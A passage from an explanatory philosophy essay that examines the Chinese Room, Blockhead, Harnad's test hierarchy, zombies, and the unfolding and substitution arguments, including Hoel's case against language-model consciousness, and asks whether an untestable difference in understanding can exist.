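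Choi also offers a general way to distinguish memorising from knowing. A system that memorises needs a longer description as it covers more cases, whereas a system that knows a subject can keep covering more cases with a description of fixed length. This is similar to Levesque's contrast between Book A and Book B. It helps explain what it means to generalise, but it is less helpful as an answer to Searle, because Choi sets consciousness aside and treats meaning, within a given subject, as whatever arrangement of functions produces correct outputs. Searle would reject that definition, because he thinks the operator could produce correct outputs without knowing what they meant.

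### Why Block doesn't need to build it

Something is logically possible if we can describe it without contradiction, and physically possible if it is also compatible with the laws of nature. A spaceship that travels faster than light is logically possible but, as far as we know, not physically possible. Block says Blockhead needs to be only logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*.

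Suppose that every king in history had been the tallest man in his palace. It would still be a mistake to say that being a king *consists* in being the tallest man in a palace, because we can easily imagine a short king. It would be a mistake even if a law of nature prevented kings from being short. Similarly, if intelligence consisted in the capacity to converse sensibly, we couldn't imagine a machine with that capacity but no intelligence. So if Block is right that Blockhead wouldn't be intelligent, the definition fails, even if the universe has too few atoms to build Blockhead.

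A behaviourist could claim instead that, by a law of nature, anything that converses sensibly is intelligent. Block replies that this would be a law of psychology, whereas the laws that prevent us from building Blockhead are laws of physics. He imagines a world where matter is infinitely divisible and creatures the size of electrons record all the conversations for us on tapes that fit inside a head. Human psychology could be the same there as here, but the machine would converse without thinking.

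This reply is less convincing. If we want to know whether to trust a test in our universe, we needn't worry about machines that could exist only under different laws of physics. Block adds that matter in our own universe might be infinitely divisible. Shieber answers that this wouldn't help, because work on quantum gravity suggests a limit to how much information a region of space can hold, however finely its matter can be divided.

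Block also looks for ways to make the machine smaller. The test could be in Basic English, which has only 850 words. And since people misread questions, get bored and ramble, a fairly small table and some of ELIZA's tricks might be enough for a machine to do as well as most people. Block admits that these measures only postpone the explosion in size. Still, a judge who has ruled out a complete table hasn't ruled out a small one supplemented by tricks, although the tricks should work less well as the conversation goes on.

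### Does anything else pass without understanding?

If the problem with Blockhead is its size, a behaviourist could require an intelligent system to converse sensibly without a store that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block thinks this gives up behaviourism, because the definition of intelligence now includes a condition about what happens inside the machine. Shieber accepts the condition but says that a judge can check it from outside by talking to the machine for long enough. If he is right, the machine's behaviour can be evidence of how it works inside, even if intelligence doesn't consist in behaviour.

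Shieber makes the further assumption that anything that passes the Turing test without such a store is intelligent. He claims only to have answered Block's argument, and says that some other argument against the test might succeed.

Block suggests a machine that doesn't use a table. A computer starts with the position, velocity and charge of every particle in your body and calculates how they will all move, including the ones in your typing fingers. It could do this for a decade by solving the same equations repeatedly. Block thought that when you do philosophy, this machine only calculates the paths of particles so as to mimic you. He conceded that he hadn't fully argued for this, and according to Shieber, he said in 2002 that his claims about exact simulations of a person went too far. We can't settle whether he was right by calculating how big the table would be.

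Shieber provides a clearer case, a six-line program that takes two Turing tests at once. It relays each judge's messages to the other, as Jones does with the moves of his two chess grandmasters. The program understands nothing and stores hardly anything, but the judges could expose it by cutting off its contact with the outside world.

That precaution would not stop Searle's operator from passing the test, because he doesn't get his answers from anyone outside. The calculations about storage don't rule him out either, since his rulebook can contain general methods, like Book B, and needn't be impossibly large. A judge who has talked to the room for an hour, on subjects of her own choosing, can be almost certain that it works out its replies instead of looking them up in a complete table. Searle would agree, but he would still say that nothing in the room understands Chinese.

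## Would testing the whole body, or every possible response, settle it?

A judge who can't tell the room from a Chinese speaker by talking to it could try a harder test. She could study what a system does with its whole body, or examine its internal workings. She could even imagine knowing how it would respond to anything that could happen to it, and ask whether she would still be missing something. Philosophers and neuroscientists have mostly asked that last question about consciousness, so their answers don't automatically apply to understanding.

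### Harnad's ladder

Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, ranks tests by how much of a person a machine has to match.

| Level | What the machine must match | How we could still tell it from a person |
|---|---|---|
| T2 | Everything a pen-pal can do in writing | Send it an object, or meet it |
| T3 | Everything a person can do with words, senses and body | Cut it open |
| T4 | The internal workings of the brain as well, so that surgeons could swap its parts with ours | Find out what the parts are made of |
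| T5 | Everything physical, down to the molecules | No physical test would help |

Harnad calls systems below T2 toys, because they copy only a fragment of what people do, such as playing chess. We learn little about the mind from them because there are many more ways to build a chess player than to build something that plays chess and does everything else a person can. Each higher level of test can be passed in fewer ways. Harnad also requires the machine to keep passing, for a lifetime if necessary. He considers fooling 70 per cent of people once scientifically meaningless.

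Harnad thinks Searle's argument works only at T2, and only against a machine that is purely a computer running a program. The only sure way to find out whether something has a mind is to be that thing, which is normally impossible. But according to strong AI, understanding comes from running the program, whatever runs it, so Searle can run it himself and report that he understands nothing. Harnad calls this "Searle's periscope" because it lets Searle see what is normally hidden from everyone else.

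Besides a program, a T3 robot needs a camera that responds to light and motors that move its arms, and Searle can't take their place by following rules. He could calculate the camera's output, but the calculation wouldn't detect any light. In answer to the robot reply, Searle put the operator inside the robot and gave him symbols from the camera. Harnad objects that the operator then does only part of what the robot does, so we can't conclude anything about the whole robot from his ignorance. If the operator instead looks at the objects with his own eyes, he sees them.

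That removes one argument against the robot but doesn't give us a reason to think it understands. Harnad gives his reason in a story in which you learn that nine friends you have known for forty years were all manufactured. Three match you only at T3, three at T4 and three at T5. All nine cry when you hurt them, although the three T3 machines don't bleed. Harnad asks which of them we could safely deprive of their civil rights, and expects the answer to be none. He concludes that T3 is the right test, because we have never needed to scan our friends' brains before treating them as people.

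The story is good evidence of how we would behave and how cautious we should be. It is weaker evidence about the robots, since we might refuse to take away their rights simply because a mistake would be terrible.

### Hauser's objection

Harnad doesn't think that passing T3 proves a robot has a mind. In a 1991 paper, where he called T3 the Total Turing Test, he went much further and wrote that there is "no evidence for me that anyone else but me has a mind". In *Reaping the Whirlwind* (1993), the philosopher Larry Hauser thought that anyone whose theory led to this conclusion should give up the theory.

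Hauser also found the conclusion hard to reconcile with Harnad's ladder. If passing either test is no evidence of a mind, then passing T3 can't be better evidence than passing T2. We also don't normally require anything like T3 before attributing a mind. We say that a dog wants to go out, although it would fail both tests, and we attribute minds to blind or paralysed people, although they would fail T3. Hauser preferred Turing's view that failing the test shows little but passing it would be strong evidence of a mind.

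In 2001, Harnad replied that a robot gives us more chances to detect the lack of a mind than a pen-pal does. He allowed that failing could count as evidence against a mind, but still held that we never get positive evidence of any mind except our own. These claims are inconsistent. If a mindless robot is more likely to fail than one with a mind, then a robot with a mind is more likely to pass, so passing must be at least slight evidence of a mind. In *Minds, Brains and Turing* (Harnad 2012), he treated it as highly probable, though not certain, that other people think. That position is much more sensible, but it implies that something we can observe about other people is evidence of their minds.

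Hauser traced the trouble to the authority Searle and Harnad give to introspection. From outside, someone in the room seems to understand Chinese. We deny it because we imagine the operator sincerely saying he doesn't, and we give that more weight than his correct answers. Hauser suggested that the operator might understand without knowing it. He compared this to blindsight, in which people with certain kinds of brain damage respond to objects they say they can't see.

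He used the same comparison against the claim that T3 is immune to Searle's argument. When the operator stands in for the robot's camera, he only needs to turn light into signals, and he might do that without consciously seeing anything. Hauser concluded that Searle can refute both tests if seeing and understanding have to be conscious, and neither if they don't.

This doesn't quite rescue Searle's argument at T3. Strong AI implies that anything running the right program will understand, so one person who runs it without understanding is a counterexample. But nobody has to claim that anything doing a camera's job will see, so an operator with blindsight wouldn't be a counterexample to anything. Hauser's suggestion about unconscious understanding is more interesting, but it is harder to accept than blindsight. As Harnad points out, people sometimes talk nonsense while feeling that they are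 making sense, but the operator would have to make perfect sense for forty years while feeling that he was producing nonsense.

### Pretenders and zombies

In the 1960s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined people who feel pain as we do but have trained themselves to hide it so thoroughly that they never wince, groan or even admit to knowing what pain is. They behave just like people who have never been in pain. If such people are possible, being in pain can't consist in behaving as if you are.

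Conversely, a philosophical zombie behaves like a conscious person but has no conscious experience. Cutrona (2005), in *Zombies in Searle's Chinese Room*, quotes Dennett's definition of a zombie as a human being who shows "perfectly natural, alert, loquacious, vivacious behavior" without being conscious at all. This definition leaves open the important question of whether the zombie's body must be like ours on the inside.

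| Case | What is the same | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect pretender | Behaviour matches that of someone who feels no pain | The pretender feels pain, and something inside is holding back the groans |
| Behavioural zombie | Behaviour matches that of a conscious person | There is no consciousness, and the insides may be quite unlike ours |
| Physical zombie | Behaviour and every physical detail match those of a conscious person | There is no consciousness |

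Cutrona's own example is a behavioural zombie. He imagines recording how a Chinese speaker called Zhang would respond to every possible series of events, then replacing Zhang's brain with a device that looks up the responses. An X-ray would reveal the device, but the zombie would react to the news exactly as Zhang would have, because the recordings include Zhang's reaction to such news.

An X-ray of a physical zombie would show an ordinary brain. Cutrona doesn't believe in physical zombies, because he thinks anything physically indistinguishable from a human being is a human being. Philosophers who take them more seriously, such as Chalmers, usually claim only that we can conceive of them without contradiction. They use zombies to argue that the physical facts alone don't determine the facts about consciousness.

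The Chinese Room doesn't need anything so extreme. Searle thinks that brains cause mental states, so he would expect an exact physical copy of a Chinese speaker to understand Chinese. His room has an operator in place of the speaker's brain, as anyone who opens the door can see. So the room is closer to a behavioural zombie, except that Searle's 1980 argument was about understanding, not experience.

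### How to unfold a network

Cutrona's device would need far more storage than the universe could hold. But other behavioural duplicates are much more ordinary in size, and they raise a problem for scientists who want to explain consciousness by what happens inside the brain.

A recurrent network is a network of artificial neurons in which signals can return to where they came from. At each step, it combines its latest input, x_t, with its own previous state, h_{t−1}, to produce a new state, and then produces an output, y_t, from that state:

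h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t) and y_t = g(h_t)

In a feedforward network, signals only move forward. Suppose we want a network that receives one number at a time and outputs the running total. The recurrent version needs a single adder that feeds its result back into itself. To "unfold" it for three steps, we build three adders and connect them in a row.

| Step | Input | Recurrent network | Unfolded network | Output of both |
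|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | The adder computes 0 + 4 and keeps the result | The first adder computes 0 + 4 and passes on the result | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | The same adder computes 4 + 2 | The second adder computes 4 + 2 and passes on the result | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | The same adder computes 6 + 5 | The third adder computes 6 + 5 | 11 |

The third output of either network is g(f(f(f(h_0, x_1), x_2), x_3)), where h_0 is the starting state. The recurrent network uses the same f three times, while the unfolded one has three copies and uses each once. This works for any f and g, however complicated, as long as we fix the number of steps in advance, because a network unfolded for three steps has no copy of f to process a fourth input.

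Unlike a lookup table, the unfolded network still calculates its answers. Levesque's table of totals was impossibly large, but an unfolded network could add the same twenty numbers with only twenty adders. So a judge can't rule out this kind of duplicate by calculating how much storage it would take.

### The unfolding argument

In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues used these networks to argue against theories that make consciousness depend on a system's causal structure, meaning which parts affect which. Their main target was integrated information theory (IIT), which holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts work together as a whole, as measured by a number called Φ (phi). Kleiner and Hoel explain in *Falsification and consciousness* (2020) that under IIT, recurrent networks have some Φ and feedforward networks have none.

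Suppose a recurrent network outputs a report that it sees a red square. Its unfolded twin outputs the same report, and the two would also give the same answer if we asked whether they were conscious. According to IIT, only the recurrent one could be conscious. We can inspect both networks to see which one has loops, but we can infer from this which one is conscious only if we already know that loops matter, which is what we wanted to test.

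Doerig and colleagues presented defenders of such theories with a dilemma. If they accept that the unfolded network is as conscious as the original, they are wrong that consciousness depends on causal structure. If they insist that it isn't conscious, no experiment based on the networks' behaviour could support them, and Doerig and colleagues concluded that the defenders' theory would then lie outside science.

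Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues replied the same year that this assumes a functionalist or behaviourist view of what can count as evidence. We each know from our own case, for example, that we see a scene as a whole, with some things to the left of others. Tsuchiya and colleagues proposed looking for physical structures that match the structure of experience. Researchers would develop a theory using people, whose reports we have good reason to trust, and then apply it to unfamiliar systems. The unfolded network's report of seeing a red square needn't count against a theory that had already succeeded with people.

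Kleiner and Hoel weren't satisfied by replies of this kind. They argued that what we know about our own experience fits more than one theory, so we still need experiments to choose between them. They also thought that ignoring all non-human reports and behaviour would be too drastic. If we did, we would have to accept a theory's prediction that an octopus felt nothing, even when the octopus acted as though it was in pain.

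We could take a middle position, treating an octopus's behaviour as evidence but giving less weight to the behaviour of a network built to match another network's outputs. We would then need a reason for the difference that doesn't come from the theory we are testing.

### The substitution argument

Kleiner and Hoel generalized the unfolding argument. In their account, a test of a theory of consciousness compares the experience that the theory's supporters predict from data from inside a system, such as a brain scan, with the experience that experimenters infer from what the system says or does. If the supporters predict that someone sees a cat and she reports seeing a dog, that counts against the theory.

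Now suppose we can change the inside of a system without changing its reports:

1. Two systems give exactly the same report, but they differ inside.
2. Because they differ inside, the theory predicts a different experience for each.
3. Because the reports are the same, the experimenters infer the same experience for both.
4. That experience can't match both predictions, so the theory is wrong about at least one system, or the inference is.

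Kleiner and Hoel conclude that if we can make such a substitution for every possible report, either the theory is false or *every* inference from a report is wrong. Their conclusion applies to any theory that makes at least two incompatible predictions, not just to IIT.

They contrast this with the theory that temperature depends on how fast molecules move. We can check that theory with a thermometer, which responds to the temperature itself. We have no such instrument for consciousness. The brain scan and the report both come from the physical system, and neither gives us separate access to the experience.

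A theory can avoid mismatches between its predictions and a system's reports by tying the predictions to the reports. A behaviourist who identifies being conscious with behaving as if you are will never find a mismatch, whatever is inside the system, but no possible experiment could count against behaviourism either. Kleiner and Hoel think this problem arguably also affects global workspace theory, which says we are conscious of information when it becomes available throughout the brain, and so available to report.

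The third step in the argument is the weakest, because it assumes that the same words are equally good evidence whatever produces them. Searle would reject this, since he thought we should stop crediting a robot with understanding once we found a formal program behind its behaviour. If he is right, "I see a cat" could be good evidence when a person says it and poor evidence when it comes from a lookup table. The theory could then be correct about both systems, and the experimenters' only mistake would be relying on the table's output.

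In *No Substitute for Functionalism* (2020), Ganesh claimed to prove that no such substitutions exist for a broad class of functionalist theories, so the argument wouldn't affect them. Hoel later responded to a criticism of this kind by arguing that if a theory's predictions always change together with the reports, the theory is as untestable as behaviourism.

Hoel also has an argument against functionalists specifically. Every input–output function that a computer can carry out has a shortest program that does so. Suppose we replace a system's program with that one. If a functionalist's prediction changes, then it differs between two systems that respond identically. If the prediction never changes, whatever program we start with, then it depends only on the responses.

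### Hoel on language models

In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel (2025) applies the argument to the models behind chatbots. He imagines three systems that give the same responses: a language model, a very wide feedforward network with a single layer between its input and output, and a lookup table. A known theorem guarantees that the wide network can approximate the model's responses as closely as we like. The table can then list the network's responses.

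Hoel argues that nothing about the table could make it conscious except its responses. So a theory that counted the table as conscious would be trivial, because no test based on responses could contradict it. But a theory that counted the language model as conscious and the table as unconscious would make different predictions for two systems with the same responses, which he thinks would falsify it. He concludes that no testable, non-trivial theory could count such a model as conscious, and therefore that the model isn't conscious.

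The last step depends on Hoel's explicit assumption that trivial theories of consciousness are false. Without it, he says, he could conclude only that no non-trivial theory attributes consciousness to these models. That is a much weaker result, because there might be facts about consciousness that we can't discover by testing.

Hoel thinks the same reasoning may not rule out consciousness in people, because we learn continually. Every experience can change the brain, so the same remark may get a different response tomorrow. A fixed table can't copy this if its only input is the latest remark. A theory of consciousness based on learning wouldn't be trivial either, because people can learn something without showing it in their behaviour.

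A chatbot can also respond differently when a remark is repeated. Hoel says this happens because it receives the whole conversation again at every turn, while the model itself stays the same. He doesn't count this as learning. He also rules out a table that works this way as a substitute for a person, because it takes in a different kind of input than a person does.

That restriction looks hard to justify. Blockhead also works from a complete transcript, but it keeps the transcript itself, so the judge types the same messages she would type to a person. Whether a system remembers her first question by storing it or by changing its own connections is an internal difference, and the substitution argument was meant to hold regardless of internal differences. If we allow tables that keep a transcript, then a possible table could also match a person's responses in a test of fixed length, and Hoel's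 argument threatens human consciousness too. To exclude such tables, we need an independent reason to think that how a system stores its past matters.

Hoel also limits his claim to basic models whose connections stay fixed while people use them. He leaves open whether a model might be conscious during training, and he doesn't think adding continual learning would be enough to make one conscious.

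### From consciousness to understanding

The zombies, the unfolding argument, the substitution argument and Hoel's proof all concern consciousness, so none of them directly shows whether anything in the room understands Chinese.

The mathematics also applies to understanding, because it doesn't depend on any assumptions about consciousness. If a recurrent network could answer questions in Chinese like a native speaker for an hour, the feedforward network made by unfolding it could give exactly the same answers to any questions asked in that hour. So we couldn't find out whether understanding Chinese requires feedback between the parts of a system by comparing the two networks' answers.

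Whether this is a problem depends on what understanding is. If it is a competence, the two networks have the same competence for as long as the test lasts, and we haven't failed to detect anything. The complaint about trivial theories is also much weaker. No experiment could refute "A good swimmer is someone who swims well", but nobody thinks that scientists who study swimming should look for a better theory. If understanding instead requires a certain kind of processing, as Block thinks intelligence does, the two networks might differ in understanding, but we could still look inside to see how each one works.

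The conclusions about consciousness apply to understanding only if nothing can understand without being conscious. Harnad supplies this premise in his 2012 paper, where he says that the operator, who can do everything a Chinese pen-pal can do, lacks what it feels like to understand Chinese. Given that premise, a proof that chatbots aren't conscious would also prove that they don't understand, and any doubt about whether a T3 robot feels anything would also be a doubt about whether it understands. Harnad allows that such a robot might really have feelings, but he thinks we will always lack an explanation of how or why it has them.

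Hauser rejects the premise that understanding requires consciousness. Searle linked the two in his later work, but he didn't rely on that link in 1980. Someone could therefore accept Hoel's proof in full and still hold that a chatbot understands, in Schank's sense, a story about a hamburger, because it can work out who did what and why.

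## Does being untestable change the argument?

Searle assumed from the start that the room's answers were perfect, so his argument never relied on a failed test. His evidence that the operator doesn't understand Chinese was that the operator would say so in English. A room that can also describe photographs and rate names for teddy bears therefore adds little to what he assumed. But such a room does affect which objections his critics can use, and some of the versions that pass the hardest tests have no operator whose ignorance could serve as evidence.

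### What happens to each premise

The short form of the argument has one premise about what strong AI implies and another about what would happen if Searle ran the program himself. An argument's validity depends only on its form, so if both premises are true, strong AI is false, however well or badly the room converses.

The premise about strong AI becomes harder to evade, because a believer can no longer point to a mistake and say the room was running the wrong program. Block and Rey could still object to how the program gets its answers, but they would have to say what was wrong with that method.

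Searle's premise about himself contains two claims, that he could run the program and that he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He supports the second claim with his own report, which better answers from the room wouldn't change. A failed test wouldn't have strengthened that support either. If the room gave a foolish answer about hamburgers, we would blame the rulebook, and the operator would understand no less Chinese than when the answers were sensible.

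Making the thought experiment untestable makes it harder to accept that the man in the room could run the program. He has to work impossibly fast to keep up with a conversation, never make a mistake, and hide the fact that he knows English. Searle can stipulate all this, but critics can object that each added requirement is impossible to meet.

Even if both premises are true, they refute less than many readers suppose, because a test-proof room challenges only the thesis that a program that passes the Turing test *necessarily* understands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the AI researchers Simon and Eisenstadt (2002) accepted that Searle had refuted this thesis, "logical strong AI". They denied that he had refuted "empirical strong AI", the thesis that someone could program a computer to satisfy our ordinary criteria for understanding. Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese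 Box*, similarly calls the argument an *ignoratio elenchi*, meaning that it misses the point at issue, if the point is whether computers can think or do think.

### Five claims that can't all be true

In 2006 the computer scientist Robert Damper analysed the argument using the philosopher Roy Sorensen's scheme for thought experiments meant to refute something. Mulder and Muller (2023) restate this analysis in *Modal-Logical Reconstructions of Thought Experiments*. The five claims in the analysis are supposed to be jointly inconsistent, so anyone who accepts four of them has to reject the fifth. The symbol □ means "necessarily", ◇ means "possibly", and □→ means "if this were so, that would be so". The right-hand column sorts the people in this debate by the claim they would give up.

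| Claim | In symbols | Who would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI is true | S | Searle |
| If strong AI is true, anything that runs the program must understand Chinese | S → □I | Someone who thinks a program might produce understanding but needn't |
| If that were so, and Searle ran the program by hand and answered like a native speaker, he would understand Chinese | (I ∧ C) □→ W | Supporters of the systems and virtual mind replies |
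| Searle couldn't come to understand Chinese in this way | ¬◇W | Hauser, Restrepo and Levesque |
| Searle could run the program by hand and answer like a native speaker | ◇C | French |

A harder test changes only C, because C includes answering like a native speaker. Each improvement to the room therefore gives slightly more support to French's argument and almost none to the other critics' arguments.

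Mulder and Muller noticed that the five claims aren't strictly inconsistent. The trouble lies in the claim about what would happen if Searle ran the program. On a standard account, due to the philosopher David Lewis, "If I had dropped the glass, it would have broken" is true because the glass breaks in the situations most like ours in which I drop it. If no sufficiently similar situation contains what the "if" describes, the whole statement counts as true by default, and nothing of interest follows from it. So all five claims could be true together if Searle could run the program only in situations too unlike ours to count. Mulder and Muller restore the inconsistency by adding a premise of this form:

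(◇φ ∧ (φ □→ ψ)) → ◇ψ

The argument assumes that if one thing is possible, and a second would be true if the first were, then the second is possible too. On their account, this principle isn't a truth of logic, so a critic can reject it. She could grant everything else and say that the operator is too far from anything real, and every repair to the room moves him further away.

This probably doesn't help strong AI much. Its defenders claim that *any* system running the program understands Chinese, which includes far-fetched systems as well as realistic ones. If they make an exception for operators who work impossibly fast, they give up the claim Searle was attacking.

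Shaffer (2009), in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, finds a more serious gap. He treats the details of the story, including the perfect answers, as stipulations that nobody can challenge one by one. The argument then depends on a further step, from the operator's lack of a Chinese speaker's mental states to the insufficiency of syntax for meaning. Shaffer describes a world just like ours except that, by a law of nature, meaning emerges from any sufficiently rich system of syntax, much as liquidity emerges in ours. The description contains no contradiction, and an operator in that world might still understand nothing because his rules weren't rich enough.

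Searle could answer that a program isn't enough by itself if it needs a special law of nature. That seems right, but it doesn't tell us whether our own world has such a law. Shaffer's example also makes the better versions of the room slightly awkward for Searle. If richness matters, it is less safe to assume that nothing has emerged from a rulebook that covers any topic than from Schank's few rules about restaurants.

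### What the verdict rests on in each version

The operator's report is good evidence about the operator, but concluding from it that nothing in the scenario understands Chinese always requires another assumption, which differs from one version to the next.

| Version | What the person inside could tell us | What else the verdict needs |
|---|---|---|
| The original room | He understands English but not Chinese | Nothing else in the room understands Chinese |
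| The operator who has memorised the rules | The same, provided he breaks off from the program to say so | No part of him understands what he doesn't |
| The operator inside a robot | The same, though he doesn't know there is a robot | A camera and motors only give him more symbols |
| The water pipes | He has been turning valves | Plumbing can't understand anything |
| The gymnasium | Each person has been following a few rules | A crowd can't understand what none of its members understands |
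| Blockhead | There is nobody inside | Looking up replies isn't thinking |

In the first three rows, the operator's testimony supports the argument. In the original room, he handles every symbol of the conversation and would know if he understood the language, so his ignorance is at least surprising. In the last three rows, we judge the mechanism directly, by intuition.

Searle loses evidence as the room improves. The surest way to pass French's questions is to copy a speaker's brain, and the operator's ignorance is weakest as evidence when the room runs such a copy. The better answers don't themselves count against Searle, but the machinery he uses to explain them leaves the operator with less to report.

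### Can we trust our reaction to the room?

Block pointed out in 1980 that Searle's argument gets its force from "intuitions that certain entities do not think". He thought such intuitions could sometimes be overruled, and that we might need to adjust our concept of understanding if certain robots turned out to belong to the same natural kind as people. We have made this kind of adjustment before with whales, which once seemed obviously to be fish.

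Block's argument about Blockhead, published the following year, depends on such an intuition. This is consistent with his earlier claim, which was only that intuitions can sometimes be overruled. But anyone who trusts their reaction to Blockhead but not to the water pipes should be able to say why. Block could say that we know exactly what Blockhead does and can see how little processing that involves, whereas a copy of a brain does as much processing as the brain itself.

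Wakefield later developed a related objection. If the claim that understanding is computation is a scientific theory, he argued, we should judge it by how much it explains, not by whether it fits what we already thought. Pinker went further and said that Searle was "merely exploring facts about the English word *understand*". He mentioned a science fiction story in which aliens can't believe that humans think, because our heads are full of meat. It seems as obvious to the aliens that meat can't think as it does to Searle that pipes don't understand Chinese.

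Hauser doubts the operator's testimony. He accuses Searle of moving from "it seems to me that I understand nothing" to "I understand nothing", and compares this with Descartes's argument that he could exist without a body because he could imagine himself without one. The comparison is a little unfair, because Descartes was inferring what is possible from what he could imagine, whereas people are usually reliable about whether they understand a language. However, no one has ever memorised a program for Chinese, so the reliability people have in ordinary circumstances may not extend to the operator.

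Dennett called the room an "intuition pump", a term he came up with while discussing it with the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Hofstadter complained that Searle invites us to identify with a being who is supposed to be human, although no human could do what he does. Damper (2004), in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, makes the point by citing the philosopher Thomas Nagel's argument that we can't really know what it is like to be a bat. Searle tells us what it would be like to be the memorising operator, but Damper doubts that Searle or anyone else knows. Damper learned his multiplication tables by rote as a child, and the more he used them to solve problems, the more he felt he understood multiplication. He concedes that, unlike the operator, he had a teacher who encouraged this.

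Damper also accuses Searle of what Sorensen called "undersupposing", which means leaving out so many details that readers fill them in differently and then argue about the result. Searle never explains how the program works. A list of harder tests doesn't fill this gap, because it adds detail about the room's answers but not about how the rules produce them. Two readers, one imagining a phrase book and the other a simulated brain, can agree on every answer the room gives and still be judging different machines.

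Damper, in *Thought Experiments can be Harmful* (2006), contrasts the room with Einstein's thought experiments. Nobody could chase a beam of light either, but Einstein worked from a well-developed theory, and astronomers could soon test his predictions during an eclipse. Even with a theory, a confident consensus can be wrong. Damper says that before Galileo, any thinking person would have said a heavy weight falls faster than a light one in a vacuum. He also said that a program able to pass the Turing test was so far off as to be science fiction. That judgement now looks wrong, but a person running such a program by hand is still as far off as he said.

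Searle has some good answers to these doubts. Sorensen himself thought that calling a scenario bizarre is not enough to refute it, because a claim about every possible system has to survive bizarre cases. In the original room, Searle also asked readers to compare the operator's grasp of the English stories with his grasp of the Chinese ones, not to give a general impression of strange machines. Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees and offered his own German as an example of partial understanding, but he said that the computer's understanding "is zero". For the operator, that judgement is about as safe as a judgement about an imaginary person can be, but the doubts are much more damaging to Searle's claims about pipes, crowds and robots.

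### The other minds reply

Searle's 1980 paper also answers the "other minds reply". According to this objection, you know that other people understand Chinese only from how they behave, so if a computer passes the same tests, you should either say that it understands too or stop saying that other people do. A room that no test can expose strengthens this reply more than any other, because Searle can no longer point to something that people do and the room doesn't.

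Turing had made a similar argument in 1950, in reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that a machine wouldn't equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing answered that, on this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. Instead of arguing about this forever, we normally adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing agreed that consciousness was mysterious, but he didn't think we had to solve the mystery before deciding how to treat a machine that could carry on a conversation.

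In Dennett's view, when we say that an animal, another person or even we ourselves believe something, we are using a tool for predicting behaviour rather than describing an intrinsic property. On this view, if the tool works equally well on the room and on a Chinese speaker, there is no further difference between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates how little the difference can seem to matter with a robot companion whose owner sadly tells it that it understands nothing. The robot agrees that a philosopher proved this long ago, and suggests that they return to discussing unreliable narrators in Brontë.

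Searle replied that the problem "is not about how I know that other people have cognitive states", but about what he attributes to them when he says they do. He argued that this can't be just running a program and producing the right output, because a system can do both without having the mental state. He added that anyone who studies the mind must assume that minds are real and knowable, just as physicists assume this about physical objects.

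Searle is right that how we detect understanding and what understanding is are separate questions. A doctor can diagnose measles from a rash, but the disease is a viral infection, not the rash. But Searle relies on the Chinese Room itself to show that the output can exist without understanding. The other minds reply fails if the room shows this, but Searle's answer gives us no new reason to think it does.

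His critics also ask why the presupposition should apply only to people. If we make it because it helps us predict what others will do and get along with them, it might help just as much with computers. If we make it because other people are built like us, we won't know whether to extend it to a visitor from another planet who can talk with us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it may be risky to withhold judgement about such visitors until after a brain scan or a post-mortem.

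It also isn't clear that we attribute a conscious experience to people when we say they understand, as Searle came to think we do. In the encyclopedia's example, someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7. You answer 12, but as you heard the question, you had the conscious experience of understanding "What is the sum of 10 and 14?" Most of us would probably say that you understood the question and had a very odd experience while doing so. This suggests that we at least sometimes use "understand" for the competence and not the experience. In 1980, however, Searle could still say that he was talking about whether the symbols meant anything to the operator, which is neither competence nor experience.

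### Can there be a difference that no test would find?

A critic might say that if no test can distinguish real understanding from what the room does, then there is no difference between them. The logical positivists of the 1920s and 1930s took a similar view of all statements about the world, which they thought were meaningful only if some possible observation would count for or against them. By that standard, "The room answers exactly as a speaker would but understands nothing" may be meaningless.

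Few philosophers still accept the positivists' principle, partly because no observation seems to count for or against the principle itself, so it fails its own test. Some truths can also never be checked. The number of leaves that fell in a particular wood on a particular day ten thousand years ago was either odd or even, although no one counted them and they left no trace. And people are bad at judging what will remain untestable. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that we would never know what the stars were made of, but within thirty years astronomers were working it out from starlight. The stars' composition was a fact even before anyone could test it.

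The principle wouldn't help the critic much anyway. The philosopher Fred Dretske compared the mental states of most machines to counterfeit money, which may look identical to real money but lacks the right history. You could find nothing wrong with a perfect forgery by examining it, but you could have caught the forger at work. Similarly, no question would expose Searle's room, but anyone can open the door and look inside. Even a strict positivist can therefore accept a difference between the room and a Chinese speaker. She would object only if Searle said the difference lay in something no inspection could reveal, as he might if understanding depends on consciousness.

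The critic can still argue, more modestly, that an undetectable difference may be possible, but that its possibility gives us no reason to believe in it. Searle needs a positive reason, and his arguments about the operator and about syntax are meant to supply one. So the dispute depends on those arguments, and the fact that no test would expose the room doesn't settle it for either side.

### Could evolution have selected understanding?

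Critics also argue from evolution that undetectable understanding would make no difference. Natural selection acts on what animals do. If a creature without understanding behaved exactly like one with it, no predator, mate or member of the tribe could have told them apart, and the one that understood would have left no more descendants than the other. Yet Searle believes both that human understanding is a biological product of evolution and that water pipes could produce the same behaviour without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a puzzle about how and why genuine understanding could have evolved.

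The puzzle is real, but the argument proves less than it seems to. Horseshoe crabs carry oxygen in their blood with a copper-based molecule, while we use haemoglobin, which contains iron. If you measured only how much oxygen arrived, you might not be able to tell which molecule had carried it. It doesn't follow that haemoglobin does nothing in us, or that selection couldn't have favoured it. Haemoglobin was competing with whatever our ancestors had instead, not with every molecule that could have done the job.

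Similarly, our ancestors who understood more may have done better than those who understood less, and none of them had to compete with a system that could match their behaviour without understanding. Searle can say this because he thinks that mental states are features of the brain, and a feature of the brain can affect what the brain does. His position would face a problem only if he held that understanding made no difference even in the brains that have it.

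Searle still has to explain what understanding contributes. If symbol handling alone could produce all the same behaviour, why didn't brains evolve to do only that? Perhaps neurons can't produce the behaviour that way, or perhaps understanding is a more efficient way to get the same results. Either answer would be a claim about biology that researchers could investigate, and neither follows from the thought experiment.

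### Armstrong's predictions

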